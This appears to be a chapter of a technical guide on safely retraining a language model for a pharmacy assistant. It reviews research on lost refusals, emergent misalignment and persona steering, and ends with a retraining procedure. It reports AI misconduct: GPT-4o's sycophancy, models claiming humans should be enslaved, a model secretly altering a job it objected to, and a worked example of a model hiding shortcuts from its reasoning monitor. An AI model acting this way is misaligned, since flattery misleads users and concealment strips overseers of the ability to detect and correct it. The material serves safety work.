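OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million and promised changes to both training and system prompts.

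The system prompt may have been part of the cause as well as the first remedy. Simon Willison compared leaked copies of the prompt and found that the earlier one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. He also quoted an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, who said that the original system message had had unintended effects. OpenAI published no measurements of how much the new prompt helped, so we can't tell how much a prompt alone could have fixed, but the company did not consider it sufficient. The full remedy was to restore the old weights, which was possible only because OpenAI had kept them.

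OpenAI's usual checks had not stopped the release. The new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the positive numbers.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions. The table shows how many harmful requests each model answered and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

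| Training | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, harmful answers | Qwen, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6 | 7.3% | 74.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0 | 63.6% | 69.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0 | 57.9% | 50.6 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2 | 4.5% | 74.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3 | 9.1% | 71.7 |

Full fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples removed most refusals. It also lowered Llama's general knowledge score by 14 points, and training on 5,000 examples brought the score close to 25, which is what guessing would get, so the settings were probably too aggressive for practical use. LoRA protected both models well when there were few examples, but it protected Llama less as the number grew. The pharmacy's 2,700 training conversations fall between these two dataset sizes.

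Guo and colleagues restored refusals almost as easily as they had removed them. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero in a model damaged by training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Making a damaged model begin its reply with "I'm sorry" also reduced harmful answers without any training, from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama. This suggests that the model could still detect harmful requests but had become less likely to start a refusal.

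Retraining may not damage safety at a steady rate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked Qwen3 8B while it trained on 5,000 harmless examples. Its weights kept moving towards those of a model trained on harmful answers. Its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 at first, then dropped below 1 even though the weights were moving more slowly. A check early in training could therefore give false reassurance.

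### A probe that still recognises harmful requests

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested on a much larger scale whether fine-tuned models lose the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*). They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Of these, 120 were LoRA adapters, one for each combination of the eight models, five harmless datasets and three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. The other 18 came from full fine-tuning of two models on three datasets.

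Before fine-tuning, the researchers fitted probes to each model's activations, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned models, using 288 new requests of each kind. Frozen probes test whether the information they detect is still in the same place and form, whereas refitted probes would only have shown that it was still somewhere in the activations.

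In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on everyday instructions caused most of the increase. With LoRA, training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models, and training on a set of coding instructions did so in 15 of 21. Training on school mathematics or medical exam questions rarely had this effect, although mathematics weakened refusals in one model by 23 to 35 points. The medical result offers only limited reassurance for the pharmacy, whose examples are conversations rather than exam questions.

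Cao and colleagues read the activations at two points: the last token of the request, and the last of the fixed markers that follow it, just before the reply begins. They measured how well the probe separated the two kinds of request:

separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of the scores

Retention is the separation after training divided by the separation before. If the gap between the averages shrinks to 0.53 of its original size and the spread grows by a factor of 1.3, retention is 0.53/1.3 = 0.41. These are the medians:

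| Where the probe reads, and which requests | Refusals kept | Refusals weakened |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request, same sources as the probe's examples | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Just before the reply, same sources | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| End of the request, other sources | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Just before the reply, other sources | 0.89 | 0.46 |

When applied at the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the reply, the scores of harmful requests had drifted towards those of harmless ones, and in the models with weakened refusals the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. The drift was largest for requests the model went on to answer. This is consistent with the model still registering harm but no longer turning it into a refusal, but it doesn't prove it, because a probe shows what information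 the activations contain, not what the model uses.

The probe was also weaker on requests from sources it had not seen, even before any fine-tuning. Applied at the end of the request with its original threshold, it caught only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from these sources. Applied just before the reply, it caught 97% to 99% but also flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. Part of its near-perfect result on the main set therefore came from differences between the sources.

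A team could keep the original probe attached after retraining and have the software block a request that the model itself no longer refuses. This is plausible because the probe's reading at the end of the request persisted in every version, and the probe needs hardly any computation. But Cao and colleagues only measured scores. They didn't block requests with the probe, count false alarms on live traffic or test it against attackers who adapt to it. Teams would have to choose a new threshold for their own traffic, and probes that do well on short requests can miss attacks inside long texts. The pharmacy would also need a probe trained on its own rule.

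### Narrow training with broad effects

Retraining can also make a model worse in ways unrelated to refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A model with this problem can give harmful answers to innocent questions, unlike one that has only lost its refusals.

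Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three kinds of explanation: training strengthens a bad character latent in the model, the model infers bad intent from the examples, or the effect comes from the training process itself.

Studies also disagree about how common this misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The models learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training earlier avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment but found it very sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but the good and bad examples had different lengths. When the lengths were matched, this rapid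 effect largely disappeared.

A pharmacy that trains a small model on accurate, courteous conversations probably faces little risk. The risk is higher for a team that trains a very large model on flawed examples, and an ordinary test may miss the damage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that three remedies used in production reduce misbehaviour, but that some of it remains and appears only with particular prompts, including harmless ones. Tests after retraining should therefore use several system prompts, not just the product's own.

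### When reinforcement learning changes something else

The studies of lost refusals trained models on supervised examples. Reinforcement learning optimises a score, so it can change any behaviour that affects the score, as happened when an update to GPT-4o rewarded flattery. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their own methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to exploit flawed rewards.

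Suppose a developer tries to discourage shortcuts, such as guessing an answer instead of working it out, by penalising the model whenever its written reasoning mentions one. At first the model takes shortcuts in 30 tasks out of 100 and mentions all of them. It can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer. If it ends up taking shortcuts in 20 tasks and mentioning them in 5, the developer sees mentions fall by 83%, but shortcuts have fallen by only a third.

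The 15 shortcuts that the model no longer mentions are also harder to find. If a developer looks for shortcuts in the finished work and doesn't score the written reasoning, training is less likely to teach the model to hide them in its reasoning.

Other unwanted behaviour may depend on a task's purpose. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered a job it had objected to. A general test of ability would probably not reveal such a tendency, whatever stage of training produced it. Developers can look for it by giving a model pairs of tasks that differ only in their stated purpose and comparing the results.

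### Steering during training instead of afterwards

Steering during fine-tuning can limit some of the damage that fine-tuning causes. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Lambert explains that, given only a written description of a trait, software can compute its persona vector as a difference of means.

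Developers can subtract an unwanted trait's vector while the finished model runs. Less obviously, they can add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative steering. Suppose matching the training replies requires an activation of 5 along the trait's direction, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply the missing 4. If the added vector supplies the 4 instead, matching the replies requires little change to the weights in that direction, and the activation should return to about 1 when the vector is removed.

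Chen and Arditi compared the two uses on the model that had learned 1,000 new facts. That training had also made it more likely to invent things, perhaps because new facts and invented ones are hard to distinguish when earlier training included neither. Both methods returned the rate of invention to its original level. Subtracting the vector at run time cut accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 37% and substantially lowered the MMLU score. Adding it during training left accuracy at 79% and largely preserved the MMLU score.

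A good MMLU score doesn't show that safety is unchanged. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the method on three models, using training data that strongly encouraged a trait. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths. With data that encouraged invention, the results at the highest strength were:

| Model | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, steered in training | Replies still showing the trait |
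|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector for invention changed refusals far more than it changed invention. This was an improvement, probably because steering prevented some of the damage that the training data otherwise did to refusals. The vector for sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, successful attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one safety test, while compliance with unsafe requests fell on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

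Steering at run time pushed both traits below 6% on every model, but these were the original models, which showed the traits in only 4% to 34% of cases before steering. The fine-tuned models started at 89% to 100%, so the results can't show which method removes a trait better. The evidence favours steering during training for preserving what a model has just learned, though it comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

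### A procedure for retraining

If the pharmacy decides to train an adapter or a full model, these steps would catch most of the problems above.

1. Keep the old version ready to run, along with its prompt, add-ons and test results. OpenAI needed about a day to restore GPT-4o even with the old weights at hand. Customers of a hosted model should check that the provider will keep the old version available.

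2. Mix safety examples into the training data. A few dozen restored refusals in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, who added them after the damage, so including them from the start is a sensible precaution that they did not test. The pharmacy should pair each refusal with a similar question that deserves an answer, or the model may learn to refuse both. If it uses reinforcement learning, it should not penalise the model's written reasoning.

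3. Save several intermediate versions and test each one. The best version for the task may come before the last one. In the runs of Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, the frozen probe's reading just before the reply had already fallen to half its original separation after 25 of the 200 training steps. Harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points, so the reading could serve as a cheap early warning.

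4. Train with at least three seeds and repeat the full safety tests on each result. In the same study, runs that differed only in their seed varied by a median of 5 percentage points in harmful compliance, and by as much as 26. The tests should include more than one safety benchmark, harmless requests, automated attacks, long tasks if the assistant has tools, and pairs of tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. Picking the best of three runs also favours a lucky one, so the chosen version needs a final test on fresh questions.

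5. Recheck every add-on with the new weights, as after any change of model. For a probe, the team should compare the old version with one refitted on the new activations, since a frozen probe can keep working at one token and fail a few tokens later.

6. Release the new version in stages, and decide in advance what would stop the release. If the pharmacy sends 5% of its conversations to the new model, it will see about 500 in a month. By the 3/n rule, a month without a failure shows only that the rate is below about 0.6%, so this stage can reveal a change as large as GPT-4o's but can't replace the 3,000 trials. Customers' ratings aren't enough at this stage either, because customers may like a reply that a pharmacist would reject. A pharmacist should read a sample of the conversations before the share increases.
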